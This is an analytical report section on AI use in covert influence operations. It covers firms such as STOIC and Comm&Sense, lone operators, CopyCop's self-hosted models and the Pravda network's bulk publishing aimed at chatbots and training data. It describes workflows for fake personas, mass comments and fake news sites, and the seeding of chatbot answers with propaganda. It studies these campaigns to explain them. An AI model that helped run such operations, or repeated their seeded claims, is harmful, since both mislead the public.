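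Anthropic judged that the Iranian planning documents would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office, and that the state media accounts produced as much as an editorial team. These are estimates of the labour that AI supplied. They don't show that anyone lost a job, because the Iranian institutions might have written fewer manuals without Claude.

The clearest example of staff cuts comes from surveillance. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit that gathered intelligence on religious affairs. The unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Analysts spend their time reading, sorting and summarising, and a model can do all three. An influence unit also has people who maintain accounts, deal with informants or put up posters, so AI is likely to replace a smaller share of its staff.

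AI companies can't determine on their own whether influence units changed size after adopting AI. They see what a user typed, but only occasionally how many colleagues that user had. A unit could have stopped replacing people who left, and its chatbot account would look the same. None of the reports gives a unit's headcount before and after it adopted AI.

### How takedown reports distort the mix

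Each company sees only the people who use its own models, and operators who run open-weight models are missing. OpenAI learned about the Chinese police units' local models only because someone asked its model for help with paperwork. This gap probably makes Chinese state bodies, and contractors with good engineers, look rarer than they are. It also hides some lone operators, but probably fewer, since Hughes and colleagues found that ordinary forum members struggled with the cost and limitations of open-weight models.

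The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases were the most notable and novel, not typical ones. That favours governments and elaborate systems over, for example, a local agency writing comments for a mayor. It may also exaggerate the variety of operators. Nine cases with very different operators make a more informative report than nine similar ones, but a rare type of operator could then get as much space as a common one.

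A company's own interests can also affect which campaigns it reports. OpenAI devoted its June 2026 report to two Chinese campaigns that attacked American technology policy, data centres or OpenAI itself, although neither attracted much attention. Equally obscure campaigns on subjects that matter less to OpenAI may have gone unreported.

Investigators tend to find operators like the ones they already know. Meta supplied the leads for Uncle Spam and No Bell, and All Eyes on Wagner, a group that tracks the mercenary company, tipped off Anthropic about the Central African case. Companies can also recognise a returning network by its old habits. As a result, Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators, especially persistent ones, are overrepresented in published takedowns relative to operators nobody has studied.

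This can miss operations such as PRISONBREAK, a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed in 2025. The accounts used AI-generated material, including a fake video of an Israeli strike on Tehran's Evin prison, to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Citizen Lab thought the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor working under its close supervision. Including PRISONBREAK would add another state-run case to the table, where Israel's only entry is a marketing firm.

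Operators who disclose more in their conversations with an AI model are easier to identify. The Iranian users hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their employers to Claude. Large organisations produce reports, contracts and plans that can identify them, and marketing firms reveal themselves by writing ordinary advertisements from the same account. Someone who asks only for short comments gives investigators much less evidence. State institutions and firms are therefore probably overrepresented among the identified operators, and careful individuals underrepresented.

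Neither company publishes a denominator, such as the number of suspicious accounts it examined or the number it couldn't connect to any operation. A higher annual total could therefore reflect more operations, more users or more investigators, although the omission doesn't favour one type of operator.

The result also depends on how a case is defined. Anthropic grouped the three Iranian institutions into one case and the four Russian state media accounts into another. Counting each institution and account separately would raise the number of state-body cases in 2026 from five to ten.

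## Have hired firms, small clients and lone operators entered?

A published takedown shows that AI brought a firm or individual into influence operations only if there is some sign that the operator could not have run or afforded the campaign without a model. In other cases, AI only made the work cheaper than hiring people, or made little difference. Nobody can observe what an operator would have done without AI, so these judgements depend on what each campaign needed and what people could already buy.

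### The trade before generative AI

Firms were selling influence operations in dozens of countries before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In *Industrialized Disinformation*, Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard (2021) counted 48 instances in a single year of private companies spreading propaganda for a political actor, and found more than 65 firms that had offered this service since 2018. The Irish Examiner's *Political parties globally spend millions to manipulate public opinion online, says report* gives the 48 as a number of countries, almost double the previous year's figure. The trade was already large and probably growing, though researchers may have searched more thoroughly the second time.

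One of the most ambitious sellers of influence operations was Team Jorge, a group of Israeli contractors led by Tal Hanan, a former special forces operative. Forbidden Stories and its partner newsrooms exposed the group in February 2023, after undercover reporters posed as consultants whose client wanted to delay an African election. Hanan told them that his team had worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns and succeeded in 27. He quoted €6 million to €15 million for interfering in an election and demonstrated software that controlled more than 30,000 fake profiles.

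Hanan denied wrongdoing, and the success rate he claimed while selling his services deserves little trust. But the reporters traced the software's fake profiles to campaigns in about 20 countries, many of them over commercial disputes. Team Jorge had more fake accounts than any operator in Anthropic's 2026 report, and it had them before chatbots were widely available, but its prices seem to have been too high for small clients.

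### Firms that sell influence

STOIC, the Israeli marketing firm in OpenAI's first report, manages political campaigns. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), it used AI to write articles and comments in English and Hebrew, and to invent people of a given age, gender and location. Its fake accounts praised Israel's Histadrut trade unions, accused pro-Palestinian protesters at American universities of promoting terrorism, and warned Canadians about radical Islamists. Some accounts that had posted about Canada later posted about the United States or India. When platforms disabled some of the fake accounts, STOIC acquired more.

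STOIC's work was careless. Several accounts used the same profile picture, and sometimes two of them replied to the same post. One fake account replied to a post about Donald Trump's taste in music by complaining that Qatar was buying up America. Meta linked 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts to the firm, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025), but OpenAI found almost no engagement except from STOIC's own accounts.

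The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs was paying STOIC $2 million to influence Democratic members of Congress, which the minister denied (Huo, 2024, *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers*). If the newspaper was right, STOIC was a state contractor, although OpenAI's evidence alone made it look like an ordinary commercial operator. In 2009, an official at Israel's foreign ministry had already said that the ministry was hiring people to post in foreign languages without having to say who employed them.

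AI can't have made much difference to STOIC's $2 million contract. Writing 100,000 comments by hand would cost $50,000 at the fifty cents each in Musser's worked example. Using a model would save about $35,000, less than 2% of the contract's value.

Comm&Sense, the Philippine marketing company behind High Five, probably saved a larger share of its costs. The company first had ChatGPT analyse posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies. It then asked for large batches of comments on each theme, usually no more than ten words long, in English or Taglish (a mixture of Tagalog and English). Most comments praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or mocked Vice-President Sara Duterte. Finally, ChatGPT wrote statistical summaries and sales pitches, apparently for the current client and future ones.

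Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos on five channels the company had set up. Other fake accounts commented under news reports on Facebook to try to flood the discussion. OpenAI found several hundred of the company's comments among the roughly 23,000 under one report from the broadcaster ABS-CBN.

People could easily have written these comments. One person meeting Cyber Front Z's staff quota of 200 a shift would produce 5,000 in five working weeks. The company behind the comments already had marketing skills and at least one likely client, so AI lowered the cost of a campaign the company could have run anyway. OpenAI believes the company tried several times to return after losing its accounts, which suggests it found the tool useful.

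Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an influence-for-hire operator that ran over 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator gave each account a persona with its own political views and used Claude to decide whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts. Claude also wrote the comments in a suitable language, wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting pictures.

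The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. Nothing they posted went viral, but the operator seems to have wanted a lasting presence that promoted moderate political positions. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but it couldn't confirm that any government was a client.

People can also do the job of choosing each persona's reactions. Suppose each of 100 personas considers 20 posts a day and a worker needs 15 seconds to choose a reaction. The 2,000 decisions would take a little over eight hours and cost about $42 at $5 an hour. Writing the comments would take longer, and several languages would require several people, but a firm with paying clients could still have hired them. AI let a smaller team run the network and keep each persona consistent, but this probably wasn't the operator's first business, since OpenAI linked it to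 the A2Z network from 2024.

LKM Company, the French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites, is a better candidate for a business that AI made possible. It registered the sites' domains within ten weeks in mid-2025. Rewriting its 8,913 articles by hand, at an hour each, would have taken one person about four and a half years of full-time work in some 20 languages. The agency could have hired freelancers, but any of them might have exposed it, as the Internet Research Agency's freelancers did. Without AI, it could probably have run a few sites in French.

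Anthropic found signs that at least one customer had an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. The sites published 318 articles about Congo, which mostly supported its government. On one day in September 2025, they posted almost identical stories about the conflict within three minutes of each other. Anthropic couldn't identify who had paid, and found no evidence that a government was directing the work.

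BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Turkish firm that targeted Malaysia, used Claude largely for programming, such as building dashboards to manage fake accounts. The dashboards included a setting for the number of artificial views each politician should receive, and one request was for a million views for Malaysia's prime minister. As a technology company, BBS could presumably have written this software itself. But without AI it would have needed people who knew Malaysian politics and could write for Malaysians, so AI made it cheaper for the firm to enter a distant market.

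### A campaign for a small client

In Trolling Stone, a for-hire operator in Pakistan worked on a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, whom media reports describe as the leader of a Russian cult. Rudnev had been under arrest in Argentina since 2025. The campaign praised him, denied that he had done anything wrong and attacked the Argentine legal system. The other ChatGPT users involved were probably in Armenia, Uruguay, Argentina and Kazakhstan. Most of them wrote in Russian, while the operator in Pakistan wrote in English.

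The operators needed to reach a local audience, but most of them apparently didn't work in its language. In October 2025 they set up Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets and filled them with short general news articles. They also translated articles about Rudnev from Russian into Argentine Spanish. Some appeared on the pages and others on accounts devoted to his case. Users in the network then generated comments to go under the posts.

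They also targeted the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". Fake accounts commented on the magazine's posts about music to complain about its coverage. Some linked to an article that appeared to refute the magazine. A Russian-speaking member of the network had edited that article with ChatGPT the day before it came out.

The Pakistani user asked ChatGPT for help carrying out written instructions, which required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. A Russian speaker had ChatGPT translate a second set of instructions into English. These explained how to make the accounts look convincing. The division of labour resembles the one between customers and suppliers in crimeware-as-a-service.

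AI probably made it possible for this supplier to take the job, since an English-speaking firm in Pakistan would otherwise have had to hire somebody who knew the language to write hundreds of comments in Argentine Spanish. It is less clear that AI made the campaign possible for the client, whom OpenAI did not identify. Anyone who could pay people in several countries could probably have paid an Argentine public relations firm. But a local firm might have charged more, and its staff might have recognised Rudnev's name and refused.

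The Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and most of the posts drew fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI still put the operation at the low end of Category Four because regional Argentine news outlets seem to have published some of its articles, though OpenAI doesn't know how they got there. If the client paid for them at the prices in the Company's leaked files, a handful of placements would have cost more than all the comments.

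The Kenyan user who praised the government and advertised shops did an even smaller job. Anthropic notes that Kenyan agencies already pay local influencers for this kind of work. AI gave an existing marketing trade a cheaper way to fill an order, and the operator chose the political messages before using Claude.

### Individuals and small teams

The best-known case of one person using AI in an election is a robocall, an automated call with a recorded message. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters heard an imitation of Joe Biden's voice telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned it. Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, told NBC News that Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording, and that making it had taken less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

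Kramer said he had spent about $500 altogether and received $5 million worth of exposure. He described the calls as a warning about the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, fined him $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from. That would also have been illegal if a human impressionist had recorded the message. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

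The case is weak evidence that newcomers have entered the field. Kramer had worked in politics for years and knew how to buy automated calls, an ordinary campaign tool. A good impressionist could have recorded the message, though probably not for $150 at such short notice. AI made the recording cheaper, but the operation still depended on Kramer's experience and the telephone network.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers with no such experience secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The researchers gave their accounts invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, they first used a second model to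 guess the user's age, gender, location and politics from earlier posts.

In their draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI accounts earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters. Personalised replies did only slightly better than generic ones. The forum suits persuaders unusually well because its users ask for counterarguments and have agreed to consider them. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

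At ten minutes a comment, people could have written the same number in about seven weeks. AI saved the researchers that time, although they still checked its comments themselves. The more important gain may have been quality, because a few academics would have struggled to write so many persuasive comments on unfamiliar subjects in other people's voices. The experiment shows that a small team can operate unnoticed in a well-moderated forum for at least a few months, but not that small teams with political aims are doing so.

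CounterCloud is a clearer test of what one person can build. In 2023 an anonymous developer using the name Nea Paw spent about two months building a system that ran with almost no human help. It collected news articles, and a language model chose which ones to answer. For each one, the model wrote an opposing article and attributed it to an invented journalist, and the system added fake reader comments and posts for Twitter. Its first targets included Russian state media. Wired reported that the system cost less than $400 a month.

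CounterCloud's developer judged its output convincing about 90% of the time. The project's monthly budget would have bought only 80 hours of a writer's time at $5 an hour, so one person could not have kept up such a steady flow of articles without AI. The developer kept the site behind a password, so the demonstration tested only the cost of generating articles, not whether they could persuade an audience or avoid platform investigators.

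The Bangladeshi user who supported the Awami League built something similar and released it. A script requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time, other software turned them into audio and video, and a third program scheduled YouTube uploads up to a month ahead. The user aimed the videos at rural people with limited literacy and boasted that nobody knew the news was fake. This is the clearest published case of AI making a lone operator's campaign possible, because producing videos on that schedule would otherwise have required a small studio. Anthropic couldn't find all the channels that used the material and saw no evidence that it had spread further.

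Some operators who appear to work alone have help. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who runs fake news websites, reportedly has support from Russian military intelligence, so his case isn't good evidence that AI has enabled individuals to run influence operations on their own.

### Influencers and content farms in India and Taiwan

Takedown reports rarely explain why somebody did or did not start an operation. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people around the 2024 elections in India and Taiwan. In Taiwan they spoke only to people who counter propaganda, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also interviewed influencers, political consultants, advertisers and the founders of AI companies. The interviews are good evidence of motives, but they can't show how common each practice is because the researchers found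 many interviewees through earlier ones.

The Indian creators were already in business, and many avoided deception because they had something to lose. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a popular Instagram page and a marketing firm, said his industry was small and nobody would hire him if he got caught doing something shady. Another influencer became more careful about facts after an arrest. Founders of AI companies turned down requests they considered unethical because they feared prosecution.

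Much of the AI content was openly artificial. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said his team made pictures of a candidate look like cartoons because the message worked whether or not people believed the image was real. Other campaigns dubbed a politician's speeches into more languages with the politician's permission. Work like this isn't an influence operation if viewers know who is speaking and can tell that the image is artificial, so counting every political use of AI would greatly exaggerate the number of new operators.

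AI was more useful for hidden work that people already did. Indian operators paid people to post large numbers of messages under a hashtag, and fact-checkers used to catch them because the wording repeated. An influencer said ChatGPT wrote more varied captions than a hired writer would. People still did the posting because their labour was cheap. Shrivastav also said local staff used ChatGPT to translate their messages into English for him, so a North Indian consultant could take work anywhere in the country. AI let these businesses work in more places but did not bring in a new type of business.

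A small fee could stop some people. Indian fact-checkers saw less use of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service, after it began charging about $1 a month. Daepp and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that paying tied each user to an identifiable account. Technically skilled operators could avoid being identified this way by running open-weight models on their own machines.

Content farms, which build audiences with whatever attracts attention, had less to fear. They earn money from advertising or sell access to their followers. They can delete old posts or rename an account before a sale, but they don't always do so. One buyer who hired an operation to post supportive comments discovered that the same accounts had previously promoted the party she opposed. In Taiwan, fact-checkers saw content farms move from text into video. These farms already existed, and AI helped them make videos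 that would otherwise have required more equipment and staff.

### Political pages run for advertising money

People still run the kind of business that entrepreneurs in Veles ran in 2016, now with AI-made material. In 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported on a Sri Lankan marketer whose network of Facebook pages published AI-made anti-immigration content for British readers. He also taught courses on how to make money this way, much as sellers in the cybercrime markets offered guides.

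Reset Tech, a non-profit that studies online platforms, found a larger group of more than 150 anonymous YouTube channels. They had published about 56,000 videos hostile to Britain's Labour government, often with AI-written scripts and synthetic voices. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that the channels had received almost 1.2 billion views that year. Their makers appeared to be opportunists seeking advertising revenue. Similar channels targeted politicians elsewhere in Europe.

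Alternatively, platforms may have attracted these people by paying them. X began sharing advertising revenue with popular accounts in July 2023, and Facebook merged its creator payment schemes into one broader programme in October 2024. Both platforms also loosened their controls on content over roughly the same period. X cut many of its moderators after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

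AI can lower the cost of making a video, but the video earns money only if the platform pays for views. Suppose a platform pays $1 per thousand views. A video that takes four hours to make at $5 an hour costs $20, so it needs 20,000 views to break even. If AI reduces the cost to $2, it needs only 2,000. The videos that Reset Tech found averaged about 21,000 views each, so on these assumptions they would barely have broken even if people had made them by hand, but would have earned about ten times their cost with AI.

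Payments matter more for operators who mainly post text, because short posts never cost much to produce. In November 2025 X started showing the country an account was based in, and users found that many popular accounts posing as American Trump supporters appeared to be in places such as Nigeria, Bangladesh and Eastern Europe. The locations weren't always reliable, but someone in Lagos who can earn dollars by provoking Americans has a good reason to do so with or without a chatbot. AI probably mattered little for many of these accounts, though it would have helped owners who wrote poor English.

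The evidence that moderation has weakened is mixed. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, still found fake engagement on sale across the major platforms in 2025, but those platforms removed far more of its fake accounts than they had a year earlier. Removing bots does little to stop a real person who runs a page under a misleading name. Looser rules on false or hateful content could matter more for such a page than looser account checks.

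Advertising payments and lax moderation explain hired firms less well. STOIC and Comm&Sense didn't need a share of advertising revenue if a client was paying them. Lax moderation may have made their accounts cheaper, but accounts already cost only cents. Demand for their services came from politics, as it had for Team Jorge.

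## Have operations grown larger?

An influence operation can grow by producing more items, adding accounts or websites, taking on more languages and target countries, or hiring more staff. It can grow in one of these ways without growing in the others. With software, the same staff can publish ten times as many articles, and one person can register a hundred websites and never use most of them.

### The size of operations before generative AI

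The largest public record of earlier output is the data Twitter released on operations it had removed. Musser used it to estimate that by December 2021, accounts linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets. Turkey's had posted 15 million, Egypt's 7 million, Iran's 5.5 million and Russia's 5 million, followed by the United Arab Emirates (4.9 million), China (3.9 million), Venezuela (3.8 million) and Cuba (2 million). Accounts linked to these ten countries had therefore posted about 81 million tweets before ChatGPT was released.

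These totals are rough because Musser estimated them from file sizes, at about 340 megabytes per million tweets. One large file covered a joint campaign by Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the Emirates, and he split it equally, giving each country about four million tweets. That is most of the Emirates' total. Many of the Egyptian and Saudi posts were automated quotations from the Quran. But Twitter's releases had long gaps, so the real totals were probably higher.

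Staff numbers are harder to compare. At its height around the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is 2.5 pieces per employee per week, whereas Savchuk's quota was at least 165 items per shift. The lower figure probably divides only the agency's American content among staff who worked on everything. A modern network could look hundreds of times more or less productive relative to the agency, depending on the figure used.

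Twitter's data can't show whether the same countries post more now. The best evidence on growth since 2021 comes from fake news websites, because their articles are dated and researchers can download whole archives.

### DCWeekly, before and after AI

The closest thing to a natural experiment is a study of DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian operation. Its journalists were fictional, and it helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts. Its other articles served mainly to make it look like a working newsroom.

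*Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) dates the site's first use of AI to 20 September 2023. Until then, the site copied stories word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and the Russian state outlet RT, and sometimes replaced the source's name with its own. After that, searches for its exact wording found no match, although its stories had the same facts, quotations and pictures as articles published elsewhere the same day. One of the first of these stories still included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

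The researchers had downloaded DCWeekly's archive before the site was exposed, and they analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. Its output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have made the increase look larger. The jump in weekly output at the switch was also statistically significant.

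Easier writing can't fully explain this, because copying a story takes less work than rewriting it. AI may instead have given the site more to publish. Before the switch, the site relied on a few outlets that already had the slant its operator wanted. Afterwards, the operator could take stories from Fox News, or translate them from Russian state media, and have the model change the tone. Some articles still contained instructions to be cynical about the US government and NATO, which the model had left in by accident. The operator also had the model score possible source articles for importance, which presumably made selection faster.

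Wack and colleagues also tested whether the site covered a wider range of topics. They used software that sorts vocabulary into 28 topics and estimates what proportion of each article, pᵢ, belongs to each topic. They then calculated each article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

An article on a single topic has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as the article is split more evenly among topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. For an article with only two topics, using natural logarithms, this is like going from a 92–8 split to an 83–17 split. But this average measures how mixed individual articles were, not how many subjects the site covered. A site that published the same mixed article every day would have a high average. The wider choice of sources is better evidence that DCWeekly broadened its coverage.

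The articles' subjects changed between June and October 2023. Another model scored each article from 0 to 1 on how clearly it concerned a given subject. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers adjusted for discussion of Ukraine and of Israel, which Hamas attacked that October.

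To find out whether quality had fallen, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Since the older articles were copied from Gateway Pundit and RT, the test compared AI with those outlets' professional writers, not with the operator's own staff.

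The study covers one site and doesn't compare it with a similar site that didn't use AI. The operator could have added money, people or other software at the same time, and output may have dropped beforehand because staff were preparing for the switch. Wack and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out such changes. They also had no information about staff or costs, so the 2.4-fold increase is in total output, and output per person could have risen by more or less.

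### CopyCop

DCWeekly was an early part of a much larger network linked to Dougan, the American in Moscow. The security company Recorded Future calls the network CopyCop, and others call it Storm-1516. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) identified twelve sites, not counting DCWeekly, that had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024. Each site seemed to upload automatically every hour. At one article per upload, twelve sites would publish 19,000 articles in about 66 days, and nobody would need to write or read them.

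The number of sites then rose quickly. According to Recorded Future's next report, the operators registered 120 more over three days in May 2024 and gave them over 1,000 invented journalists. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) found more than 300 new sites between January and September 2025, including 94 aimed at Germany, 141 posing as French news outlets and 35 posing as American ones. The network also started publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

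The number of sites exaggerates the size of the operation. Nine of the new sites were sections of a single web address, and two of those initially duplicated older CopyCop sites. Of the 35 American sites, only six had carried the network's own fabricated stories or come up on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news. Recorded Future thinks the operators usually keep filling such sites with AI-written articles until they need one for a fabricated story.

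The number of these fabricated stories, which people seem to plan and produce, has not grown in the same way. According to Odessa Journal, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, attributed 24 major false narratives to Storm-1516 in 2025 and 15 to the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik combined. DCWeekly alone had helped spread more than a dozen false stories by the end of 2023. The counts come from different researchers and periods, but they suggest that the network added hundreds of sites without a comparable increase in stories.

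### Who pays for CopyCop

Dougan has long denied working for the Russian government. In March 2024 he said he owned several of the sites but they weren't part of a Russian operation. When NewsGuard later asked him about 139 French-language sites, he said he had never heard of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025). The European Union sanctioned him in December 2025.

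In November 2026 hackers published data from John Dougan's devices that contradicts his denials. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Bernhard and Hock, 2026) reports that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, financed his work. In 2022 and 2023 his contact Yuri Khoroshevsky regularly sent him proof of payment for running the fake sites. Khoroshevsky reportedly belonged to a GRU unit responsible for sabotage and political influence. This fits documents The Washington Post had described two years earlier, which showed a GRU officer funding Dougan (Dissent, 2024, *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show*).

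Little of the money seems to have reached Dougan. His messages in Lyndell's *Johnny on the spot* (2026) show that he complained about low earnings and, in 2022, had to borrow money to show a healthy bank balance when he applied for residence. By 2026 he was threatening to leave for Belarus. If he ran most of the sites, the GRU spent only a small part of the money on labour.

The GRU reportedly helped to fund servers on which Dougan could run his own language models, so that no AI company could cut him off. Recorded Future thinks he probably used one of two "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, which other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. Such changes can make a model worse at following instructions. One CopyCop article began with a disclaimer from the model that it couldn't visit websites and that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Another included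 a note from the model that the text to be rewritten was unclear. In January 2025 Dougan told a meeting in Moscow that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news.

CopyCop was still active in 2026. Bernhard and Hock report that it tried to stir up voters before the state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. This activity shows that CopyCop survived exposure and sanctions, but it doesn't show whether the operation still had over 300 working sites.

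### Operation Overload

Operation Overload is a pro-Russian campaign that imitates real media outlets and sends its fakes to journalists and fact-checkers. Researchers at CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and Reset Tech counted 230 different pieces of content from it in the year to June 2024. They found 587 in the eight months to spring 2025, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. The monthly average almost quadrupled, from about 19 to 73. The operators made most of the later pieces with AI, and the researchers attributed the rise to free online tools.

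The number of stories probably rose less than the number of pieces, because AI let the operators turn one story into several pieces, such as a picture, a video and a fake article, each counted separately. CheckFirst's *Webinar "Operation Overload"* also reports record numbers of impersonations and targets, so the operators may have been putting in more effort as well as producing more with the same effort. These counts end in spring 2025, so they can't show whether output kept rising after that.

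### The Pravda network

The largest series involves hardly any original writing. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish posts from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in bulk. VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign influence operations, exposed it in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, a company in occupied Crimea. Nelly P. (2026), in CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, gives a total of 15,046,455 articles between June 2023 and 28 October 2026, on 88 websites in 47 languages. From the annual figures, it's possible to work out how fast the network was publishing:

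| Period | Articles | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to December 2024 | 3.0 million | About 5,000 |
| 2025 | 6.8 million | 18,600 |
| 1 January to 28 October 2026 | 5.2 million | 17,300 |

CheckFirst describes the network as still growing. The total number of articles is still rising, but daily output fell by about 7% in 2026 after more than tripling in 2025. The dataset grew from 7 to 15 million articles partly because CheckFirst recovered articles it had missed, so that increase overstates the network's growth.

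Counts of the network's websites are even less consistent. Le Courrier de France's *Ce réseau russe publie des milliers d'articles que presque personne ne lit* (2026) reports that the French state mapped 193 sites. In February 2025 CheckFirst and DFRLab counted 140 subdomains, or sections of a web address, aimed at more than 83 countries and regions. The latest count is 88 websites. Researchers were counting different things, so the falling numbers don't mean the network shrank.

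Copying and scheduling software could have produced nearly all of this growth. One German-language site in the network published 1,687 articles in one day in June 2023. Machine translation, widely available long before chatbots, would have been enough for any posts that needed translating. If all 300 of CopyCop's newer sites published one AI-written article an hour, they would produce 7,200 a day, less than half of the Pravda network's output.

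The war in Ukraine is another reason for the growth, unrelated to AI. Google's *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026) describes how pro-Russian operators have developed new assets faster since the full-scale invasion in 2022. The Russian government can pay for more propaganda when it wants more, and CopyCop, Operation Overload and the Pravda network all serve its aims.

### Did each person produce more?

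Total output rose in all of these series, but output per person is harder to establish because none includes staff numbers. In Musser's worked example, AI lets the same staff produce almost four times as many posts. The increases at DCWeekly and Operation Overload are similar, but this could be a coincidence.

CopyCop is the strongest case for higher output per person. Its sites rewrite and publish articles automatically, and Dougan, who is underpaid and has some help, seems to run most of them. However, Recorded Future thinks the Center for Geopolitical Expertise prepares most of the fabricated stories, and AI's effect on that work is less clear. Higher output per person also hasn't necessarily meant smaller teams elsewhere, since the Chinese police unit described in OpenAI's report had 300 operators in one province.

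### What is all this content for?

Few people read most of these articles, but the articles still help CopyCop make a new website look established. That only takes enough articles to fill the front page and an archive, so it doesn't explain why the Pravda network publishes 18,000 a day.

Search engines and chatbots are a more likely reason. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, the Russian contractor behind Doppelganger. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises the findings. The agency planned networks of reference sites, some resembling Wikipedia, to attract search traffic and influence chatbots' answers. Its German project was meant to have about 200,000 pages, with hundreds of edits a month. Bloomberg found that at least three of the Wikipedia-style sites went online before their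 hosting provider blocked them. The documents are good evidence of what the agency wanted to do, but they are proposals to a client and don't show that the method works.

A propaganda article can reach a chatbot's answers if a developer trains the model on it or if the chatbot finds it in a web search. DFRLab found around 40,000 English-language articles from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. That is less than 2% of what the network's main English site has published. Developers also filter the archive, so an article's presence there doesn't mean that any model learned from it.

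Chatbots' answers provide more direct evidence. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time (Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka, *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence*, 2026). Those models are now several generations old, but the problem apparently hasn't disappeared, since Euronews reported new examples in July 2026 (*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026). NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew the network had spread, though. Ordinary users ask about these much less often, so 33% isn't the share of all chatbot answers that contain Russian propaganda.

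Researchers disagree about whether chatbots cite such sites because of the number of articles they publish. Some argue that chatbots cite them on obscure subjects because there is little credible information to find. If so, one article on a subject nobody else has covered could matter more than a thousand about a German election. Publishing in 47 languages would still help, because the network would be more likely to have the only article on a subject. The Social Design Agency's Armenian project would also be more promising than its much larger German one.

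In March 2025 CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites across 44 language versions of Wikipedia. It also found 153 mentions of the sites in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. An editor who is short of sources may not notice that an article is a copy of a Telegram post. Only a few careless people have to add such links for the network to gain from them, even if it has almost no regular readers.

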